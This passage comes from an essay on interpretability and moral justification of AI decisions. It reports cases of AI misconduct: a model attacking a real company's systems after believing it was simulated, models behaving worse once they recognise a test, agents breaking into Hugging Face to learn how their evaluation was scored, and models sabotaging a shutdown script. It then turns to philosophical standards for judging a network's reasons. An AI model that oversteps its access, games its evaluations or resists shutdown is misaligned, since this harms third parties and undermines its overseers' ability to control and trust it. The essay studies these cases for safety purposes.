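
Anthropic's measure also counts acts such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the gap between 33% and 0.3% for the same model is so large that neither number is a good estimate of what it would do outside a test.

Anthropic's best evidence that training influences biased reasoning comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that branched off from the same point partway through training. One received more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the shared starting point averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more of these exercises about 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model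 lazier, and now considers this a mistake. It did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

That comparison supports Anthropic's explanation, but the scores came from simulated scenarios, so the extra training could also have made the model better at recognising simulations. The institute's data give some reason to worry about this, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better if it infers that researchers are judging its conduct, but worse if it infers that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated.

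Steering could help distinguish these explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested, and the model behaved worse in some scenarios. If Mythos 5.1 attacked more often after the same treatment, its better record would be partly due to recognising tests. If it did not, that would favour the training explanation, provided the steering had removed the recognition.

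An outside check may also help. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents in its September assessment. The institute is sharing its own transcripts with METR too. METR had already investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026, it reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

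### Why laboratories changed their priorities

None of these investigations reconstructed the circuit behind an attack. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued for investigations like these in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They said their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on safety problems, and would judge its methods by whether they helped with measurable tasks.

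The team had made slower progress than it had hoped towards complete explanations of neural networks, and its tests of sparse autoencoders had been disappointing. It argued that researchers without a concrete task can easily mistake a convincing explanation for a useful one. Models had also begun to behave in ways worth investigating directly. The team recommended trying simple methods first, and cited the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful work that did not require a full account of the network.

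Earlier in 2025, two members of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda, used simple methods to investigate why some models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. They read the chain of thought and reworded the instructions, the same approach as the edited transcripts in the Mythos 5 case. The sabotage disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. This suggested that the more likely cause was confusion about priorities, rather than the drive to survive that many people had inferred.

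Anthropic already had reasons from its own results to move in the same direction, and did so in December 2026. An attribution graph explains a single token, and often not satisfactorily, while the Mythos 5 transcript contains almost 1,900 actions, many with long passages of reasoning. Investigators needed to know which facts would have stopped the model, and they learned more about this from editing a few lines than from any of the activation readings.

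## From the cause of an action to its justification

Anthropic's researchers edited a few lines of a transcript and found which facts would have stopped Mythos 5. This result counts against the model only if an agent ought to stop when it has good evidence that its target is a real company. That premise is easy to overlook because nobody disputes it when the action is breaking into a stranger's database. In hiring, lending and medicine, people disagree about which facts ought to change a decision, and no experiment on a network can settle those disagreements.

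### Two premises

An argument from a mechanism to a verdict about soundness usually has this form:

1. Across situations D, factor F makes a difference to whether the network takes action A.
2. Under standard S, F should (or should not) make a difference to A in those situations.
3. Judged by S, the mapping is therefore sound (or unsound) in its use of F.

Probes, patches, circuits and edited transcripts provide evidence about the first premise, but the second must come from another source, such as a law, a contract, a professional code or a moral argument.

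The conclusion covers only F. One misused factor is enough to make a mapping unsound, but showing that the whole mapping is sound requires accounting for every other factor that affects the action. A network that uses skill properly may still misuse race. The two premises must also cover the same situations. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, race made almost no difference with a simple prompt but often made a large difference with a realistic one. Anyone who had combined the simple-prompt result with a rule about real hiring would have reached the wrong verdict.

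### Two rules that agree on every applicant

Suppose a factory gives applicants a skill test scored from 0 to 100. Last year 500 people applied. All 200 who lived north of the river scored 60 or more, and all 300 who lived south of it scored less. The factory's network invited the 200 northerners, which fits two rules equally well:

skill rule: invite if score ≥ 60

postcode rule: invite if the postcode is north of the river

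An auditor cannot tell from the 500 applications and decisions alone which rule the network follows, however good her statistics, but she can find out by changing one entry at a time on a successful application.

| Application | Skill rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|
| Score 75, north (the original) | Invite | Invite |
| Score 75, south | Invite | Reject |
| Score 45, north | Reject | Invite |

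Editing the form is enough here. Intervening on the activations becomes useful when other entries, such as a school or a previous employer, also reveal where someone lives, because changing one entry would then make the form inconsistent.

The same ambiguity arose in research that Lee and colleagues discuss, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some popular datasets for this task had a flaw that let a model get many answers right by reading only one of the two sentences. Later tests found that models trained on such data did not necessarily rely on this shortcut, though it was reasonable to suspect that they did. A shortcut that could explain a network's correct answers is therefore only a possible explanation until someone tests whether the network uses it.

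Suppose the factory's auditor finds that the network follows the postcode rule. This is a fault, because the factory wants skilled workers. Now suppose a lifeboat station on the north bank uses the same network to choose volunteers. The station trains its volunteers from scratch, and they have to reach the boat within minutes of a call. It should therefore choose people by where they live, and the skill rule would be unsound for its purposes. The auditor's experiment and result are the same in both cases, and only the standard for judging the rule is different.

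### Standards for outcomes

Some standards concern only results. In US employment law, a practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but screens out one group much more than another. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of such an impact. If a network invites 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. This calculation doesn't require looking inside the network. The employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job, which mainly requires evidence about what predicts good work.

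Under an outcome standard, knowing the mechanism matters because it helps predict outcomes in cases that nobody has tested. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that every evaluation is a prediction about how a system will perform once people use it. He distinguishes a system's score on a test from the capability that produced the score. An agent's success rate in a set of mazes falls if someone adds harder mazes, but the largest maze it can reliably solve should stay the same. Knowing which rule a hiring network follows helps with prediction in the same way. The skill rule and the postcode rule have identical records, but if half the applicants on each side of the river are skilled next year, the postcode rule will get half of its decisions wrong while the skill rule will still make no mistakes.

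Burden also points out that the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways cases can vary. An application with 20 yes-or-no entries can be filled out in about a million (2²⁰) ways. If the factory knew that only two entries mattered, it could check just their four combinations, but it would first have to establish that the other 18 never matter.

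### Standards for factors

Other standards restrict what a decision may depend on. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, and it can be wrong even if the overall selection rates are equal. Lee and colleagues give such rules as a reason to examine mechanisms, since a violation may not show in any single output.

As with the hospital's colleges, violations are easier to show than compliance, because compliance requires that race never affect a decision, directly or through a proxy. The standard must also define what counts as a proxy. In a segregated city, the postcode rule would sort applicants by race without representing race. A strict standard would prohibit this, while a narrower one would prohibit it only if someone had chosen the rule because of its racial effect. Mechanistic evidence can partly separate the two cases. For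 example, Karvonen and Marks largely removed a model's preference for certain colleges by editing its representation of race, which suggests that the colleges had been proxies for race.

A duty to give reasons is a different kind of factor standard. US lenders have to tell people the specific reasons for refusing them credit, and a stated reason is a claim about what drove the decision. Suppose a lender uses a network that refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000 or has been in their job for under two years. An applicant earns $25,000 and has been in her job for one year, and the lender tells her that her employment history is too short. If an auditor changes one year to five, the network still refuses, because her income is enough to rule her out by itself. If the auditor first raises her income to $40,000, making the same change to her employment history reverses the decision. The stated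 reason was therefore true but incomplete, even though changing her employment history alone made no difference.

An auditor who wants to refute a stated reason has to show that it makes no difference to the action, even when nothing else prevents it from having an effect. Confirming that the stated reason is complete also requires proving a negative, because the auditor has to show that no other factor mattered as much.

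### Acting for the right reasons

The most demanding standards concern why an agent acted. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* starts from Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing but deserves no particular credit, because profit is not what makes fair pricing right. This would be true even if pursuing profit always led to right actions. On Arpaly's view, a right action is praiseworthy if the agent did it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits's *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) defends a similar account. A network that always acts rightly could still fail this standard, as the grocer does.

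Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, contrast this view with an older one, on which the agent must do the action because it is right. Arpaly gives counterexamples to the claims that this motive is sufficient and that it is necessary. Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish, wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. He acts out of concern for morality, but her being Jewish should not count as a reason. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, he does so because he has come to see Jim as a person, which is an excellent reason even though he doesn't recognise it as one.

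The two views call for different experiments on a network. On the older view, researchers would look for a representation of rightness and test whether it causes the action. On Arpaly's, they would look for representations of the facts that make the action right, such as that someone will be hurt. A model could represent "this is wrong" and still have a reason as bad as Ron's for refusing a request. It could also write out a poor moral argument and still act on the facts that matter, as Huckleberry does. Finding a "morality" feature would therefore not be enough to show which considerations the network acts on. None of this implies that a network deserves praise or blame.

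Critics object that people who act for the right reasons may still be right only by accident. Someone who helps a friend because the friend is in need might also help her rob a shop. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies that some reasons are conditional. If a friend's need is a reason to help only when helping wrongs nobody else, then an agent who responds to that reason will also be sensitive to the condition. An experimenter can test for this with cases where the condition fails. A model that gives medical details because a user needs them should stop if the details would be used to poison someone.

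Researchers also cannot apply the standard without some view of what makes actions right. A utilitarian holds, roughly, that rescuing a drowning child is right because it produces the most well-being overall, but most rescuers are thinking of the child. Markovits argues that her account, combined with utilitarianism, would implausibly deny credit to nearly all of them, because their reason for acting does not match what makes the rescue right. She takes this as an objection to utilitarianism. Someone checking a network's reasons would face the same problem, because a representation of the child's danger would be the right cause under one moral theory but not quite under another.

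Arpaly also describes two ways people fail to respond to moral considerations. Some don't see the consideration, like a mother who cannot grasp that her grown son might be entitled to run his own life. Others see it but are not moved enough by it, like Mary, who knows she promised to return a book but doesn't want to go out in the cold. In a network, the first is a failure of h, which never represents the consideration, and the second is a failure of g, which gives it too little weight. The two failures need different fixes, and distinguishing them requires either evidence from inside the network or careful questioning.

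### Mechanisms that respond to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a test, much like an interpretability experiment, of whether the mechanism that produced an action responds to reasons. They hold the mechanism fixed, vary the reasons for and against acting, and consider what would happen. The mechanism must be receptive, meaning that it recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones. It must also be at least weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one possible situation with sufficient reason to do otherwise, it would do otherwise for that reason.

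Mythos 5 might well pass both parts. It could usually recognise that its attack would harm a real person, and although clarifications alone did not stop it, adding an explicit instruction not to attack usually did. This shows how weak the reactivity requirement is. Fischer and Ravizza made it weak to explain why people who rarely act on good reasons can still be responsible for what they do. A sound mapping has to respond to good reasons far more often than this requirement demands.

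They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which depends on how the agent came to see itself and has no obvious counterpart in a network. They offer no general account of when two situations involve the same mechanism. Interpretability could help by showing whether the same components operate in both, though researchers would still have to decide how much overlap is enough.

### The right cause by the wrong route

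A good reason can cause the action it supports without being the reason for which the agent acted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories are possibly the most widely accepted accounts of intentional action. In Donald Davidson's version, people act for a reason when a desire and a belief cause what they do. But Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, but he does not let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

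Suppose a request for a poison recipe activates a model's representation of harm so strongly that the later layers produce gibberish. The user gets no recipe, which is the right result. Removing the representation makes the model write the recipe, and adding it to a harmless request prevents a useful answer. By the usual tests, the representation is both necessary and sufficient for withholding help, even though the model has broken down rather than refused.

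Further experiments would expose this case. A model that withholds help because of the harm should also decline moderately harmful requests, answer the harmless part of a mixed one, and stop declining when the danger is removed from the request. Tracing the circuit might also show that the layers that normally compose a refusal were not involved. But Davidson, who required that reasons cause an action "in the right way", thought it hopeless to specify what that way is. Keil defends this pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. If they are right, researchers can rule out particular deviant routes but cannot write down a general test for acting on a reason.

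### What a label assumes

So far the factor F has had a clear name, such as skill or postcode. Researchers have to name the factors they find inside a network, and the name they choose can bring in the second premise unnoticed. Suppose a team finds a direction that separates a model's true statements from its false ones and calls it "honesty". The sentence "honesty caused the answer" then sounds like approval. But the direction might represent the truth of a statement, the model's confidence in it, or the presence of a truthful character in the text. None of these is the same as honesty. An honest person can, for example, make a false statement by mistake. Burden's discussion of constructs, which are qualities that nobody can observe directly, suggests testing whether the direction predicts honest behaviour in tasks unlike those used to find it.

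Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about a feature labelled "sycophancy". It is active when a model flatters people, but a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. He also argues that concepts alone explain too little. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on it. Even a complete proposition is not enough. A lending model might represent that members of some group are often denied loans, and it matters a great deal whether the model believes this or aims for it.

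Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence as it works. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain move probably wins, and the goal of making that move. Reason logging, a further version, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it. Such a log would come close to what the first premise requires under a reasons standard. Existing methods fall well short of this. Researchers can check a probe for a belief-like state against known facts, but they usually have no comparable record of a model's goals against which to check a probe for goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find separate concepts without showing how they combine. A chain of thought is already written in sentences, but these may not match the process that produced the action.

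He answers the objection that networks have no minds, and so no beliefs, by defining "belief" and "goal" broadly enough to cover even a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and aims at another. These broad definitions are reasonable for prediction, but they carry less moral weight, since a thermostat's "goal" is no evidence of ill will.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which can mean a pattern inside the model or the thing that the pattern represents. They imagine three circuits that researchers using standard methods might label "deceptive" because each conceals information the model has. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain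 and tells them to seek emergency care. Developers should probably remove the first and keep the other two, but they can't determine this from how the circuits work. They need to consider whether the person denied the information has a right to it and how much its absence harms them. The circuit that protects addresses arguably isn't deceptive under the usual definition, which requires intentionally causing a false belief.

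They also give some evidence that philosophy has improved experiments. Early studies used a model's activations to decode whether sentences were true, and described this as finding what the model believed. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and used interventions to test whether the directions their probes found affected the model's outputs. This supports the claim that the field needs philosophical arguments more strongly than the claim that it needs philosophers, since interpretability researchers could sometimes supply the arguments themselves.

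### Whether good behaviour is enough

Julia Haas and colleagues defended a reasons standard for language models in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Co-author Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a person's, but that a model can perform well without understanding. A model may have learned both the standard moral problems and the commentary on them from its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. They also report that some models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

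Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which specifies less about why the agent acts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is contested whether the term applies to language models at all.

One argument for judging models by their behaviour is that people judge each other this way. Patients trust surgeons without inspecting their neurons. If a model did the right thing in every situation, including strange ones designed to expose faults, it is hard to see what danger would remain. Behavioural tests can also distinguish the factory's two rules, which give different decisions for a skilled applicant from the south.

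The tests that Haas and colleagues recommend are themselves behavioural, which strengthens this argument. They want new problems that models cannot have memorised, with variations in both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, a lie to one's spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Much of the dispute is therefore about which behaviour to test. The rest concerns two kinds of case. In the first, nobody can test the behaviour, so knowledge of the mechanism helps with prediction. In the second, the behaviour is always right and only the reason is wrong, as with the grocer in a world where profit always leads to fairness. The second kind probably doesn't matter to an employer who wants fair decisions, but it does matter to someone deciding whether a model deserves moral credit.

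Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, use models' outputs to argue that models are better at moral reasoning than sceptics think. An earlier benchmark had scored models' essays on moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own checklists. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays had scored 68–72%.

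The result shows that the essays understated what the models could identify. But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model whose essays scored only 54%, also covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either moral knowledge is common even in weak models, or a long list easily covers most points. In both cases, the test measures whether a model can name considerations, as Mythos 5 could, and not whether they influence its actions.

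A third approach tests whether a model can defend its decision. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, hold that interpretability cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas, identified the type of argument each model used, and asked it the standard critical questions for that type. A model that argued from consequences, for example, was asked how likely those consequences were. Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored all the answers, including their own. The method doesn't require agreement on the right verdict, so a utilitarian and a defender of strict duties can both score well.

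The models generally defended themselves well, and they defended the reasoning they wrote before the verdict better than the justification they gave afterwards. For every model that could be compared, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument in at least 20% of dilemmas. This is a reason for caution about relying on the justification, although for two of the models the "reasoning" was only a summary supplied by the company. More importantly, a good defence shows that a decision can be justified, but not that the justification produced it.

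### Refuting a justification

David Hume observed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. His objection applies here because no number of facts about a network's weights can show that it acts as it should. The inference therefore needs its second premise.

But justifications usually contain facts as well as norms. When the factory tells a rejected applicant that it turned her down for lack of skill, it relies on the norm that skill should determine the decision and the factual claim that it did. If changing her score never alters the decision and changing her postcode does, the factual claim is false and the justification fails. The applicant can accept the factory's norm and hold the factory to it without defending a moral theory of her own.

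The refutation removes the factory's reason for the decision but doesn't show that the decision was wrong, since the applicant may lack the skill. The factory could also change its defence and argue that postcodes are a fair basis for hiring, but it would have to do so openly.

Excuses can fail in the same way. Anthropic's explanation, since withdrawn, was that Claude believed its targets were simulated. That belief could excuse the attacks only if it caused them, and the resampling experiments removed most of the evidence that it did. This is true regardless of what an agent with that belief would have been entitled to do.
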